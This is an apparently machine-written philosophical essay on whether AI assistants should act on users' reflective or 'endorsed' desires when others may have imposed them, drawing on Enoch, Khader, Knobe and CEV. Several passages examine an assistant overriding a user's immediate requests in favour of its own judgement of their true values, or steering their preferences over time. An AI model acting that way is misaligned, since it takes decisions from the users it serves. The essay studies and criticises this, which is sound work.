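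The result therefore depends on which true beliefs the test supplies. If it supplies only facts, it will remove some religious wishes and not others. A man who wants to be rid of his attraction because he thinks all gay men end up lonely may change his mind when he meets some who haven't, but a man who thinks God forbids it may learn every relevant fact about gay life and still want to be rid of it just as much. If the test also supplies moral truths, it gives the answer most of Larry's defenders want, but the assistant has to know them.

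Anita Superson's *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) raises a more general problem. She argues that traditional tests of this kind, which require full information and the absence of psychosis, don't exclude deformed desires such as women's "slavish" ones. Susan Babbitt's treatment of the Deferential Wife shows how this could happen. Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose to defer even with complete information, sound reasoning and a vivid sense of every consequence, because being inferior to men is part of who she takes herself to be. In Hill's description, she already believes that women are at least men's equals in mind and body, but thinks their proper role is to serve.

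To solve this, Superson adds that deformed desires are irrational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth. This would exclude the wife's desire, but it makes an informational test partly substantive, and it is harder to check whether someone appreciates her worth than whether she knows a fact. Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her as hysterical. She comes to doubt her competence on grounds that the medical establishment accepts and that she has good reason to trust. Her reasoning is intact, and an assistant that examined it would find no error, but she no longer thinks she is fit to run her own life.

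Still, an assistant can carry out part of the information test without predicting anything. It can tell the believer what research has found about attempts to change attraction, tell the student how people in her parents' chosen career spend their days, and tell the dieter what their present weight means for their health. If the wish then fades, there is no need to decide whether it was the person's own, but a wish that survives may be either the person's own or only deeply rooted.

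### The people we wished we were

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is for box B. The full proposal combines better information with other improvements. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together, and would then act where those wishes agree. The proposal is for humankind as a whole, but each condition is also a natural way to spell out what one user "would endorse on reflection".

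The condition about the people we wished we were matters most here. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an example in which Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will strengthen over the years, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by his earlier plan. It concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

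The same steps apply to Larry. He believes that attraction to a man never justifies a relationship, and he hopes to become someone who feels no such attraction. The AI extrapolates from this hope to a Larry whose attraction is reduced. That Larry is horrified that he nearly asked Ted to dinner, so dinner with Ted is not part of Larry's volition. The AI never asks where Larry got his idea of the man he wished to be, so whatever his parents contributed to that idea becomes part of what he "would want".

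Yudkowsky could reply that Larry would also know more, and would therefore lose the belief that makes him wish for the change. That helps if the information test works, but the result then depends on the order of the changes. If Larry first learns that his attraction is harmless, he keeps it and loses the wish. If he first becomes the man he wished to be, he loses the attraction, and may see no reason to want it back when he later learns that there was nothing wrong with it. The problem is made worse because a person's volition is supposed to include only the desires he would want it to include, and the AI settles this before it asks what his extrapolated self wants. If the AI asks Larry which desires to include before informing him, he will exclude his attraction from the start.

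A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes hypothetical people who know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or more ability to modify themselves. Self-knowledge might help someone who has forgotten where a norm came from, but Larry remembers, and he has been praying for more ability to modify himself.

Yudkowsky's own cautions offer more protection. He says a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky adds that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but a chat assistant guessing at someone's wishes from a few messages is much more like the human helper. He also wants a young AI not to guess when a person's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory. Larry's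 wishes depend on the order of the improvements, so the AI should presumably not guess at them.

Yudkowsky would give our distant, improved selves much more power to stop something than to start it. That seems sensible for a machine that might remake the world, but it could backfire in a personal assistant. Many imposed ideals are prohibitions, such as those against eating cake, having a boyfriend or arguing with one's husband, and an assistant that gave more weight to "no" than to "yes" would be especially likely to defer to them.

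### When the norm itself is false or harmful

Stoljar directly evaluates the norm behind a preference. She starts from what she calls the feminist intuition, that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity can't be autonomous. Her main example, as described in Lee's *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (2022), is Kristin Luker's study of women who had access to contraception but took risks with it and later had abortions. Some had learned that respectable women don't plan for sex, or that having a child makes a woman more worthy. Stoljar argues that these women could pass every procedural test but lacked normative competence, which requires true beliefs and the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions. They had accepted a false norm so completely that they couldn't see it was false.

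Elizabeth Sperry objects that Stoljar infers too much from what the women did. A woman who wanted to marry in the 1960s might have known that some men wanted proof of fertility, and acted accordingly without believing that her worth depended on her fertility. One of Luker's interviewees stopped using contraception because being responsible for it spoiled sex. The six mothers presented the same difficulty, because they said the same words in very different states of mind.

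Lee raises a different problem, using the example of a macho man who beats his wife to remind her of her place and respects himself for it because he learned that this is what men do. Like the women, he has absorbed a false norm and can't see that it is false, so Stoljar has to say that he is no more autonomous than they are. Lee finds this implausible because, if the man stopped, a few people might think him soft, whereas a woman who took charge of contraception could damage her reputation and her chances of marrying.

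This criticism is strong if autonomy means control over one's life, since he plainly has more of it. It is weaker if the question is whether a norm is someone's own, because he may have accepted his just as uncritically. An assistant can refuse to help him dominate his wife without deciding whose norm he is following. But Lee's attention to consequences suggests that it would be useful to ask the student or the believer what would happen to them if they stopped wishing for this.

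Enoch offers two counterexamples to any test based only on a desire's content. In the first, somebody uses unjust means, such as secret conditioning, to replace a person's bad desire with a good one. The new desire has admirable content but isn't the person's own. In the second, a woman goes hungry for her husband's sake in a society where nobody expects it, purely out of a love she fully identifies with. Her choice may be unwise, but it looks like her own. Martin adds cases in which someone names all the right values. A university student who had performed in physically abusive pornography told an interviewer that the work had given her back her agency. Martin thinks such women really are pursuing autonomy, through the limited means their culture offers them. A dieter who says they want to feel strong and in control may be doing the same, and an assistant that searched their words for a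 belief in female inferiority wouldn't find one.

Serene Khader's test uses a norm of basic flourishing, but she doesn't require the norm to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we believe the person might be persuaded to change it after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. People from different cultures would decide what basic flourishing includes through actual deliberation. To give them a chance of agreeing, Khader keeps the standard low, with adequate nutrition as an example.

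A standard of basic flourishing is low enough that many imposed desires would meet it. The student could flourish at a basic level in a safe, well-paid career that she never wanted. Khader could answer that she isn't trying to find out whose desire it is. She rejects the idea that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy, and wants to identify deprivation that people have reason to help with. An assistant could use her test to notice that a dieter is eating dangerously little, but the test would be much less useful for a dieter who is healthy and miserable.

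### Desires that injustice produced

Enoch's own test counts a preference as less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The woman who goes hungry fails this test no matter how strongly she endorses her preference, because she formed it in a society that routinely violates her rights. Enoch says someone acting on such a preference is more like a pawn in another person's game than the author of her own life. He means his account to cover commitments to values and principles as well as preferences, so it can apply to higher-order desires.

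The words "in the appropriate way" are needed because an injustice can cause a desire without making it any less the person's own. Suppose a kidnapper holds someone for years in a room with a piano, and the victim comes to love playing it. Enoch suggests that this love is still the victim's own because the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to how it developed. For a desire to be less the person's own, he requires the shaping to be sensitive to the fact that the circumstances are unjust, though he admits that he can't make this fully precise.

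A harder example is a man whose father beat him, and who therefore wants never to want to hit anyone. Injustice towards him shaped this wish, and he formed it because the beatings were unjust. Yet few wishes seem more fully a person's own. Enoch has an answer, because he allows people to make a preference their own afterwards, perhaps by endorsing it once they understand how they got it. The man has presumably done that. But the motives behind the later endorsement must not have the same defect, so an assistant trying to determine whether the believer had made his wish his own would have to ask the same question about the motives behind his endorsement.

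Enoch also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice behind it was and the larger the part that injustice played in forming it. The preference may still be autonomous if something else would have produced it anyway. The dieter's wish, for example, might come partly from contempt for fat people and partly from a doctor's sensible advice. It may still be autonomous if the advice would have been enough by itself, but the dieter may not know whether it would have been.

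The test misses pressure that is not unjust. The student's parents were a little less cheerful when she talked about painting, and it is far from obvious that this violated her rights. Enoch can accept this because he treats the absence of injustice as only one of several conditions, so a desire may still fail another. Other readers will worry that he excludes too much, since on a demanding theory of justice hardly anyone's preferences are fully autonomous. He replies that this would be a sad truth about politics and not a fault in his theory.

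Enoch's distinction between two values called autonomy may be more useful to an assistant than his test. Someone has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and nonalienation if her own deep commitments determine the outcome. In a footnote, he imagines a woman committed to sexual modesty who, in a weak moment, wants to sleep with the man she is having a drink with. If he agrees, that may go against her commitments, but it respects her sovereignty. If he declines only because of her commitments, he may fail to respect it. The example is slightly awkward, since anyone may decline sex for any reason. A better example would be an assistant that refused, because of her commitments, to help her write to him afterwards.

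Endorsement-based assistance gives up some sovereignty for the sake of nonalienation. This may be a fair exchange for the woman in the bar if her modesty is her own. But if injustice produced her commitment to modesty, the assistant overrides her decision without bringing her life any closer to commitments that are really hers. The man giving up painkillers is in a better position than she is in either case. His instruction on Monday was also an exercise of sovereignty, so the assistant follows something he decided whichever of his two messages it acts on.

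### Five people, eight tests

The table shows the results of applying each test to the wishes described earlier, with some details added that a real conversation might leave open. The student's parents rewarded her with warmth, and she can say only that they would be disappointed. The dieter mainly wants to be thin and defends this fluently. The believer's church taught him its rule openly, and he has thought about how to defend it. The wife learned as a girl that good wives agree with their husbands, is proud of her upbringing, and can give no reason beyond her husband's opinions. The man is addicted to pills that he doesn't need for pain, and his sister asked him to stop. "Passes" means that the test gives no reason against treating the wish as the person's own.

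| Test | Student | Dieter | Believer | Wife | Man giving up painkillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural independence | Depends on whether selective warmth is manipulation | Depends on whether advertising is manipulation | Depends on whether he feared being shunned | Passes, if nobody threatened or deceived her | Passes |
| No alienation on learning the history | Fails, if she feels tricked | Fails, if they feel used | Passes | Passes | Passes |
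| Answerability | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Survives true factual beliefs | Depends on what she learns about the work | Depends on how far health was the reason | Passes, if he still thinks God forbids it | Passes | Passes |
| Fits the person they wish they were | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Normative competence | Depends on what children owe their parents | Fails | Fails, if the rule is false | Fails | Passes |
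| Basic flourishing | Passes | Passes, unless they go short of food | Depends on whether a loving partnership is a basic good | Depends on how much she gives up | Passes |
| No injustice in its history | Depends on whether her parents wronged her | Depends on whether beauty norms wrong them | Fails, if stigma did most of the work | Fails | Passes |

All eight tests give the same result only for the man giving up painkillers. But if he had chronic pain, took the pills as prescribed, and wished he didn't want them because his family called him an addict, he would fail several of the tests he now passes. The condition about the person one wishes to be gives the same result for everyone, so on its own it can't distinguish imposed wishes from others.

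Some of the disagreement would remain even if an assistant knew everything about a user's life, because that knowledge wouldn't settle which test's result matters. The believer passes Christman's test because he is grateful for his upbringing, but he fails Stoljar's if the rule he learned is false.

Other tests require information that an assistant lacks. To apply procedural independence or Enoch's test, it would need to know what other people did years ago and how much difference that made. To apply Christman's or Khader's test, it would have to predict how someone would react to discoveries they haven't made or circumstances they haven't faced. The tests of normative competence, basic flourishing and injustice also require moral judgements that data about the user can't supply. An assistant is best placed to apply the tests of answerability and factual information, since it can ask for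 reasons and provide facts, but people who confidently defend an imposed norm can pass both.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 people hold a higher-order desire that others imposed on them. An assistant asks questions that correctly flag 80 per cent of these people and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the rest. It would flag 32 people, half of whom hold desires that are their own. Of the 68 people it cleared, 4 would hold imposed desires, or about 6 per cent. But a test that accurate would be remarkably good. If the questions were as weak a guide to imposed desires as parents' conditional regard was to introjection, they would correctly flag 57 per cent of the people with imposed desires and wrongly flag 43 per cent of the others. About 16 per cent of the people cleared would then hold imposed desires, only slightly less than the 20 per cent in the whole group.

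Premise 4 therefore holds for the student, the dieter, the believer and the wife, but not for every endorsement. An assistant can sometimes have good reason to think a wish is the person's own, for example when a man gives an explicit instruction, explains it in his own words, and wants to avoid a serious harm that anyone can check. It will much less often have good reason to conclude that someone else imposed a wish. If it has to act before it knows, it can give the believer accurate information and help him answer the dinner invitation as he asks, without telling him which of his desires is really his.

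## The danger of putting the assistant's norms in their place

An assistant that told the believer which of his desires was really his would be taking sides in his life. If it concluded that his church had imposed his wish, and gave the wish less weight, it would stop enforcing the church's norm but might start enforcing its makers' norms instead. Some of the strongest warnings about this substitution come from feminist philosophers, who themselves have little liking for the norms the assistant would be discounting.

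### Everyone learned it somewhere

Social origin alone can't disqualify an endorsement, since people learn all their values with other people's help. Campaigners against conversion therapy got their convictions from parents, friends and books. An assistant's developers also learned their values from others, so they have none free of social influence to offer instead.

Yet people tend to ask where a wish came from when they already dislike it. Begon observes in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that we may mistrust a woman's unconsidered preference to undergo female genital cutting, but not an equally unconsidered preference to avoid it. That reaction seems right, but how the two women formed their preferences can't be the reason for it, since both gave the matter equally little thought.

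The objection to endorsement-based assistance avoids this mistake in principle, because a desire counts as imposed only if other people influenced it and the person has not made it her own. But an assistant can seldom check whether she has made it her own. It can easily see the influence, because users mention their mothers and their churches, so it may judge by the influence alone.

### What a bargain is worth

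Uma Narayan writes about the Pirzadi, secluded Muslim women who can describe both the burdens of veiling and the standing it brings them. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, stresses that money is also involved. The women depend on income from a shrine, which attracts people partly because the women are visibly pure. A reformer who closed the shrine would leave them poorer. Narayan objects to calling such women dupes and says they have "real stakes" in the arrangement. They have made what the scholar Deniz Kandiyoti called a bargain with patriarchy.

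An assistant could damage such a bargain without knowing it existed. Suppose a Pirzadi woman writes that she wishes she minded the veil less. The assistant recognises an oppressive norm and encourages her to trust her discomfort. It doesn't know that her family's income comes from the shrine, and she may not think to mention that in a message about clothes.

Khader's own example is closer to the lives of many people who use assistants. Lydia is a lawyer and a woman of colour. She straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes, keeps a certain figure and is careful to be agreeable, asserting her interests selectively and indirectly. In return she may get better cases and promotions, and white colleagues may be less likely to think of her as hostile. All this takes time and money, and it may reinforce the expectation that women like her should do it. But if she stopped, she would suffer for it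 and the norm would probably survive, because changing a norm usually takes many people acting together. Advising Lydia to "be yourself at work" would mean asking her to make sacrifices for a reform that might not happen.

Khader mainly criticizes theories on which autonomy partly consists in living under fair social conditions. These theories imply that if two women have the same thoughts and wishes, the one in the less just society is less autonomous. Khader agrees that injustice harms her. But people usually appeal to autonomy when they claim the right to run their own lives, so these theories seem to give oppressed people a weaker claim to decide for themselves than the people who dominate them have. They also give anyone who already doubts oppressed people's word a respectable reason to keep doubting it.

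An assistant that discounted endorsements with injustice in their history, as Enoch's test might suggest, would create the same imbalance. It would readily help a banker who wishes he enjoyed golf, but question a poor woman who wishes she were more patient with her in-laws. Khader adds that what looks like a mistake about one's own interests is often a correct judgement about what the person would lose through a change. An assistant that treated the woman's wish as a symptom of injustice would miss any such judgement behind it.

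Khader argues mostly against hard paternalism, which puts a heavy burden on what someone chooses, as a ban does. An assistant that asks a question or hesitates imposes a much lighter one. Neither her argument nor Narayan's implies that anyone must help people resent their bargains less. Still, Khader points out that Lydia might grow to enjoy doing her hair and being agreeable. Taking those practices away would then deprive her of something she cares about, however she came to care about it.

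### Believing people who say they are content

On average, disabled people report being about as satisfied with their lives as other people, and sometimes more so. Many non-disabled people find this so surprising that researchers call it the disability paradox. One way to explain it is to call disabled people's contentment adaptive.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns that such explanations, when people misapply them, "can simply entrench pre-existing biases". For example, someone who assumes that disability is a tragedy hears a disabled woman say that she likes her life, and concludes that the tragedy has distorted her judgement. If she had said she was miserable, he would have believed her, so nothing she could say would count against his assumption. An assistant that took every expression of contentment with a strict religion as evidence of indoctrination would reason the same way.

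Begon takes the warning seriously but thinks it would be a mistake to drop the concept. If officials took everyone's satisfaction at face value, people who didn't recognise their own mistreatment might never get redress, and the mistreatment might not even count as such, because "no one complains". She proposes separating the question of how well a person's life is going from the question of what society owes her, since the person may be a reliable guide to one and a poor guide to the other. For example, city officials can accept a wheelchair user's word that he is happy and still be obliged to provide him with a ramp.

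This distinction often removes the assistant's need to challenge anybody's wish. If a mother says she is content at home, the assistant can believe her and also tell her about free nursery hours if she qualifies for them. Begon also notes that people's answers about what they would choose in other circumstances can be reliable when their choices and apparent satisfaction are not. The mother whose town has no nursery places may sound resigned when the assistant asks how she is, but answer at once when it asks what she would do if a place came up.

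The distinction helps less with the believer, who isn't asking what society owes him. If he says he would still want to be rid of his attraction in a world without stigma, he may be right, or he may be unable to imagine such a world. Anyone who still calls his wish imposed has to rely on their own judgement of him, and psychologists have studied how people make such judgements.

### Whose side is the true self on?

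Knobe (2011) discusses Mark Pierpont, who was once an important figure in the evangelical effort to "cure" gay people. Pierpont started by handing out tracts in gay bars and later travelled the world, sometimes speaking to crowds of thousands. He was attracted to men himself and constantly struggled to suppress it. Some readers will say that the attraction was the real Pierpont and his religion suppressed it, while others will say that the real Pierpont was the man of faith and the attraction was a temptation. Knobe, as quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), thinks people decide between these readings partly by asking which kind of life is worth living. In the same post, the writer Noah Millman rejects both readings, saying of the desire and the repression that "They both come from him."

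Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested Knobe's idea in three studies. In the first, 130 people read short descriptions of someone "different from you in almost every way" whose behaviour had changed for the better or the worse. A neglectful father might have become a devoted one, for example, or the reverse. Participants then said whether the new behaviour came from the person's true self, from their "surface self", or from neither. The instructions defined the surface self as what the person had learned from society or others, so the choice was much like the one an assistant would face in separating a user's own desires from imposed ones. Participants credited the true self much more often when the change was for the better.

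The second study asked 201 people about changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. WORLD's *The real me* describes an item about Jim, who used to be homosexual but is now married to a woman and no longer has sex with men. Participants rated whether something deep within Jim had always been calling him to stop. Conservatives tended to agree and liberals to disagree, and items that appealed to liberal values produced the opposite pattern.

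The third study described a man much like Pierpont, a Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In another version, the man believes that same-sex relationships are fine but has negative feelings about them. Participants tended to see the man's true self in whichever side supported behaviour they considered good, regardless of whether that side was a belief or a feeling. A liberal reader could therefore side with the first man's feelings and the second man's beliefs, and think in both cases that she had simply noticed who he really was.

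Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. The table gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared, which is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in answers that an effect accounts for after setting other effects aside. By a common rule of thumb, 0.14 or more is large.

| Effect | Original | Replication |
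|---|---|---|
| Good changes reflect the true self more than bad ones (choice of answers) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| The same (rating scale) | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Liberals and conservatives each favour changes that fit their own values | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first effect was smaller but still large. The political effect, which the original study had barely detected, was much bigger, though Lee and Feldman also changed the rating scale and the wording of some items. They left out the third study partly because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States. The evidence about the man torn between his faith and his attraction is therefore thinner than the evidence for the general tendency.

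A later blog post, *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024), applies these findings to Frankfurt's kind of example. Most people think that an addict's unwanted craving for heroin, like Mimi's, isn't part of her true self. Suppose Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it and she wants to fit in. Few people would say that her true self is the part that wants to get over the aversion. Both women reject something they feel, so the rejection can't explain why people judge the two cases differently. Knobe thinks people respond to whether the desire is for something good.

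That would explain why Mimi and Larry seem so different. It also suggests why endorsement looked so promising, since the desires people disown in real life are often bad ones. Knobe's last example removes the moral cue. Sandra is drawn to one university subject and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she ought to study another. Knobe reports that most people identify her true self with the urge rather than the considered judgement, though the post gives no figures. An observer who judges this way would tend to tell the student that her wish to want her parents' career wasn't really hers, before hearing anything about her parents.

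*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) suggests that even judgments about weakness of will depend on whether the observer finds the behaviour good or bad. If the believer goes to dinner with his colleague, his pastor will probably see a lapse and his colleague will see honesty. Lang's adviser has to decide whether a user is lapsing or has changed his mind, and it could make the same mistake of judging by its own norms while appearing to apply only the user's.

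None of these experiments shows that observers are wrong. A reader has good grounds for thinking Larry's attraction is harmless, and perhaps a person's deepest self is drawn to what is good. But then the observer is reporting a moral view and should defend it as one. If she presents it as a discovery about Larry's psychology, she claims an authority over him that she doesn't have.

### What a language model would probably decide

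Language models learn from what people write and from how people rate their answers, so they may well have picked up the same habit. If so, it matters which values they read into a user's true self.

The available measurements of language models' views are fairly consistent. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared nine models' answers to nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Models that developers had tuned with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. They poorly matched the views of people over 65 and those who often attend religious services. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues put questions from international values surveys to five of OpenAI's models, including how important God is and whether homosexuality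 is ever justifiable. The answers of all five resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Developers have since replaced all these models, and a model's answers to a poll may not predict how it treats a user. Still, if asked to sort authentic desires from imposed ones, a model with such leanings seems likely to call a wish imposed more often when the wish is religious, traditional or deferential. It would tell the believer that his disapproval came from his church, but it would be less likely to tell a man raised in the same church that his wish to feel comfortable around gay couples came from his friends, although they may have pressed him just as hard. The model might be right about both men, but it would have judged them by comparing each wish with its own values.

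Researchers could test this with mirrored pairs of cases. The two people in each pair would be under the same pressure and have reflected equally on their wishes, but one wish would point towards a liberal norm and the other towards a conservative one. An assistant that judged fairly whether a wish is the person's own would classify both cases alike. There seems to be no published test of this kind on current assistants. If an assistant failed it, the damage would be wider than one biased counsellor could do, because millions of users would get judgements biased in the same direction and few would have a second assistant with different leanings for comparison.

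Developers could try to keep the makers' norms out of an assistant's answers by telling it about the user's culture, but this would bring the community's norms back in. Tao's team found that instructing the later models to answer like a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories. Similarly, if a developer told an assistant to answer the believer as a member of his church would, it would become more likely to repeat his church's view of his attraction.

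*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns of a "tyranny of creator values". The warning is about a single powerful system that its builders say will serve all of humanity. A personal assistant has much less power, and its users can close the chat. But people tell it things they tell nobody else, and some ask it who they really are.

### Questions instead of verdicts

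An assistant could also leave the sorting to the user, as Forethought's coach would when it helps people separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want". The user might keep a journal or leave voice notes. The coach would mostly think out of sight and let the user talk, occasionally repeating something back, asking a question or challenging something that seemed wrong. It would also work out small experiments with the user. For example, the student might spend a week shadowing someone in the career her parents chose and write down each evening whether she was curious or merely relieved that the day was over.

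The coach protects the user's right to draw the conclusion, which is what an outsider's verdict mainly takes away. It also suits people who want to know whose wish they have, as the student might. But the coach's own values can still influence the user through what it chooses to challenge. It would also use emotional cues, and guilt is as hard for a coach to interpret as it was for Lang's adviser. Forethought suggests that a builder might try simulating "the version of yourself you most endorse". Larry's version would not be attracted to men, so he would be taking advice about his attraction from a version of himself that lacks it.

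A conversation with the coach on Monday about why he wants to stop could strengthen the man's resolve to give up painkillers, but on Friday night he could use the same patient, open-minded questions to talk himself into taking them. Forethought says the coach isn't meant for people in a mental health crisis and should refer them to experts, but his situation on Friday may not look like a crisis. Nobody appears to have tested the coach. Forethought also expects that many of the people who would benefit most from it are too fixed in their beliefs to try it.

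### Treating the ideal and the lapse alike

A developer could reduce the danger from both directions with a few plain rules about how an assistant handles a user's stated ideals.

If the assistant asks the dieter why they want cake after all, it should be equally willing to ask why they want to be thin. Questioning the ideal as readily as the lapse would remove the advantage that Lang's adviser gives to whatever families and communities taught first, without requiring the assistant to say that any ideal is bad. But the question could hurt the man with the pills if it came at the wrong moment. The assistant could ask him on Monday, when he sets the instruction, and not question his reasons on Friday. Answering would take him a few minutes, and the assistant could show him his own words later.

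It could also let users withdraw an earlier instruction without justifying it. The believer, who couldn't explain why his rule no longer seemed right, would only have to ask the assistant to stop holding him to it. An assistant that had only guessed at his ideal from old messages should drop the guess even faster.

This rule could cost the recovering addict a great deal, because his Friday message is a withdrawal. If it took effect at once, his instruction on Monday would have been worthless. But a delay could protect him without requiring him to win an argument. When he gives the instruction, the assistant could offer to make any withdrawal wait 48 hours. On Friday night he could cancel the arrangement without giving a reason, and on Saturday morning he could change his mind again. A craving would often pass in that time, while a real change of mind would usually last. The delay distinguishes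 the two by how long they last, which seems fairer than going by how well someone argues at midnight. (The assistant should refuse to help with dangerous or illegal purchases in any case.)

The believer never asked for a delay, so his withdrawal would take effect immediately. If he had asked for a delay two years ago, he would have to wait at most two days, though he could still miss a dinner in that time. Someone else, such as a drinking friend, might also press a user to withdraw a good resolution, and an assistant that doesn't ask for reasons can't detect this. The screen-time experiment didn't compare waiting periods with demands for an explanation, and a trial that did would be worth running.

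The assistant could also prevent third parties from setting a user's ideals. A husband who pays for the subscription couldn't add "more patient with me" to his wife's goals, and a pastor couldn't edit the believer's. Other people could still pressure a user to enter a goal, as they can with Lang's adviser, which has a similar safeguard. Users should therefore be able to see every ideal the assistant has recorded and delete any of them without anyone else finding out.

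Secrecy is a loss to the man giving up painkillers, who may want his sister to know if he stops trying. He could name her as someone the assistant will tell, as Covenant Eyes users name an ally, without letting her change his goals. It is harder to decide whether he should be able to remove her without her knowing. Allowing this would weaken the protection he wanted, but forbidding it would also trap the man whose church leader told him to install the software. A short delay before a silent removal might be a tolerable compromise, though it would leave the second man exposed while he waited. No one seems to have tested any version of this with assistants.

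### Standards for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone's preferences can determine what an assistant should do, because preferences change, conflict and sometimes come from oppressive norms or addictive surroundings. They propose that developers instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role. For a general assistant, this would be the ideal of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

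They suggest some of what the ideal would include. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which option is best. It leaves room for people's values to grow and doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, and may try to dissuade someone who, out of anger, wants to hurt another person.

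This approach can protect the believer from overreach, since a good assistant would neither campaign against his church nor help a program that promised to change him but probably couldn't. Like the advice the American Psychological Association's task force gave therapists, it doesn't require knowing whether his wish is his own or socially imposed.

The difficulty comes back when the ideal gets more specific. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. That is close to the rule that caused the trouble, and the wife who wishes she were more deferential will describe deference as one of her values. Someone also has to decide what counts as good assistance. For judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about it. In the believer's case, that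 would include both gay people who left their churches and those who stayed and are glad they did. A developer who consulted only the first group would be settling the answer in advance.

The man giving up painkillers loses little under a role standard, since almost any group that wrote one would want an assistant to take his Monday instruction seriously. As for testing, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already train models on judgements of whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which are standards for a role even if the developers call them preferences. So the training method works in general, but that doesn't show how well such a standard handles imposed desires, for which their paper offers arguments but no experiments.

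### Limits on changing people

Kanwal and Tran focus more on what an assistant does to its user over months. They assume it will influence what people want, and they propose five constraints developers could use to keep that influence within bounds. The levels of a person's preferences should support each other. At the end, the person should approve of how things went. The assistant should limit how far and how fast it shifts preferences. It shouldn't add to the factual errors behind those preferences. And when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

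The first two would not protect the wife, because she would probably satisfy both once she had become like Hill's Deferential Wife. The limit on influence could stop this. Kanwal and Tran compare how a person's preferences develop with the assistant to how they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and cap the difference.

The earlier toy model, in which the adviser's filtering raised the believer's endorsement of his church's rule from 1/3 to 2/3, shows how the cap would work. After *t* weeks of filtering, the gap between his endorsement and what it would otherwise have been is

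gap = (1/3)(1 − 0.925^*t*)

Suppose the developer caps the gap at 0.1. The gap is 0.09 after four weeks and 0.11 after five, so the adviser would have to stop filtering in the fifth week, long before his endorsement reached 2/3. Applying the cap wouldn't require knowing who had imposed what. The cap would also restrain an assistant that pushed him away from his church, so it protects him from the makers' norms too.

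The same equation described the man giving up painkillers, so the cap would also make his assistant stop once it had raised his resolve by 0.1. This is a serious drawback, because he wants to change and has asked for help. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and that intervention may then be needed. But someone has to decide who qualifies for the exemption. Most developers would exempt the addict. Some would also exempt the believer to free him from stigma, while his pastor would want him exempted so that the assistant could turn him away from sin.

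A better baseline might soften the problem. Kanwal and Tran mention that a human tutor could be the right comparison for an educational system. For the man with the pills, it could be a good addiction counsellor, who would also be expected to change him. It would be harder to agree on a comparison for the believer, because a therapist of the kind the task force recommended and a minister from his church would lead him in different directions.

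The constraint about keeping options open seems more promising for both men. It would favour a reply to the colleague that postpones dinner over one that ends the friendship, at least while the believer is undecided. It would also favour keeping the other man off the pills, because addiction tends to reduce people's options. The constraint on factual errors does not cover moral disagreement, so an assistant could follow it without deciding what God wants.

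Kanwal and Tran present this as a formal sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure a person's preferences, how large the caps should be and what to use as the baseline. For an assistant in ordinary use, the baseline may be the hardest to supply, because nobody can observe what the believer would have come to want if he had never installed the assistant. A developer could estimate the baseline by randomly giving similar users different versions of the assistant, but that would show only the average shift, and some users could move much further without anyone noticing.
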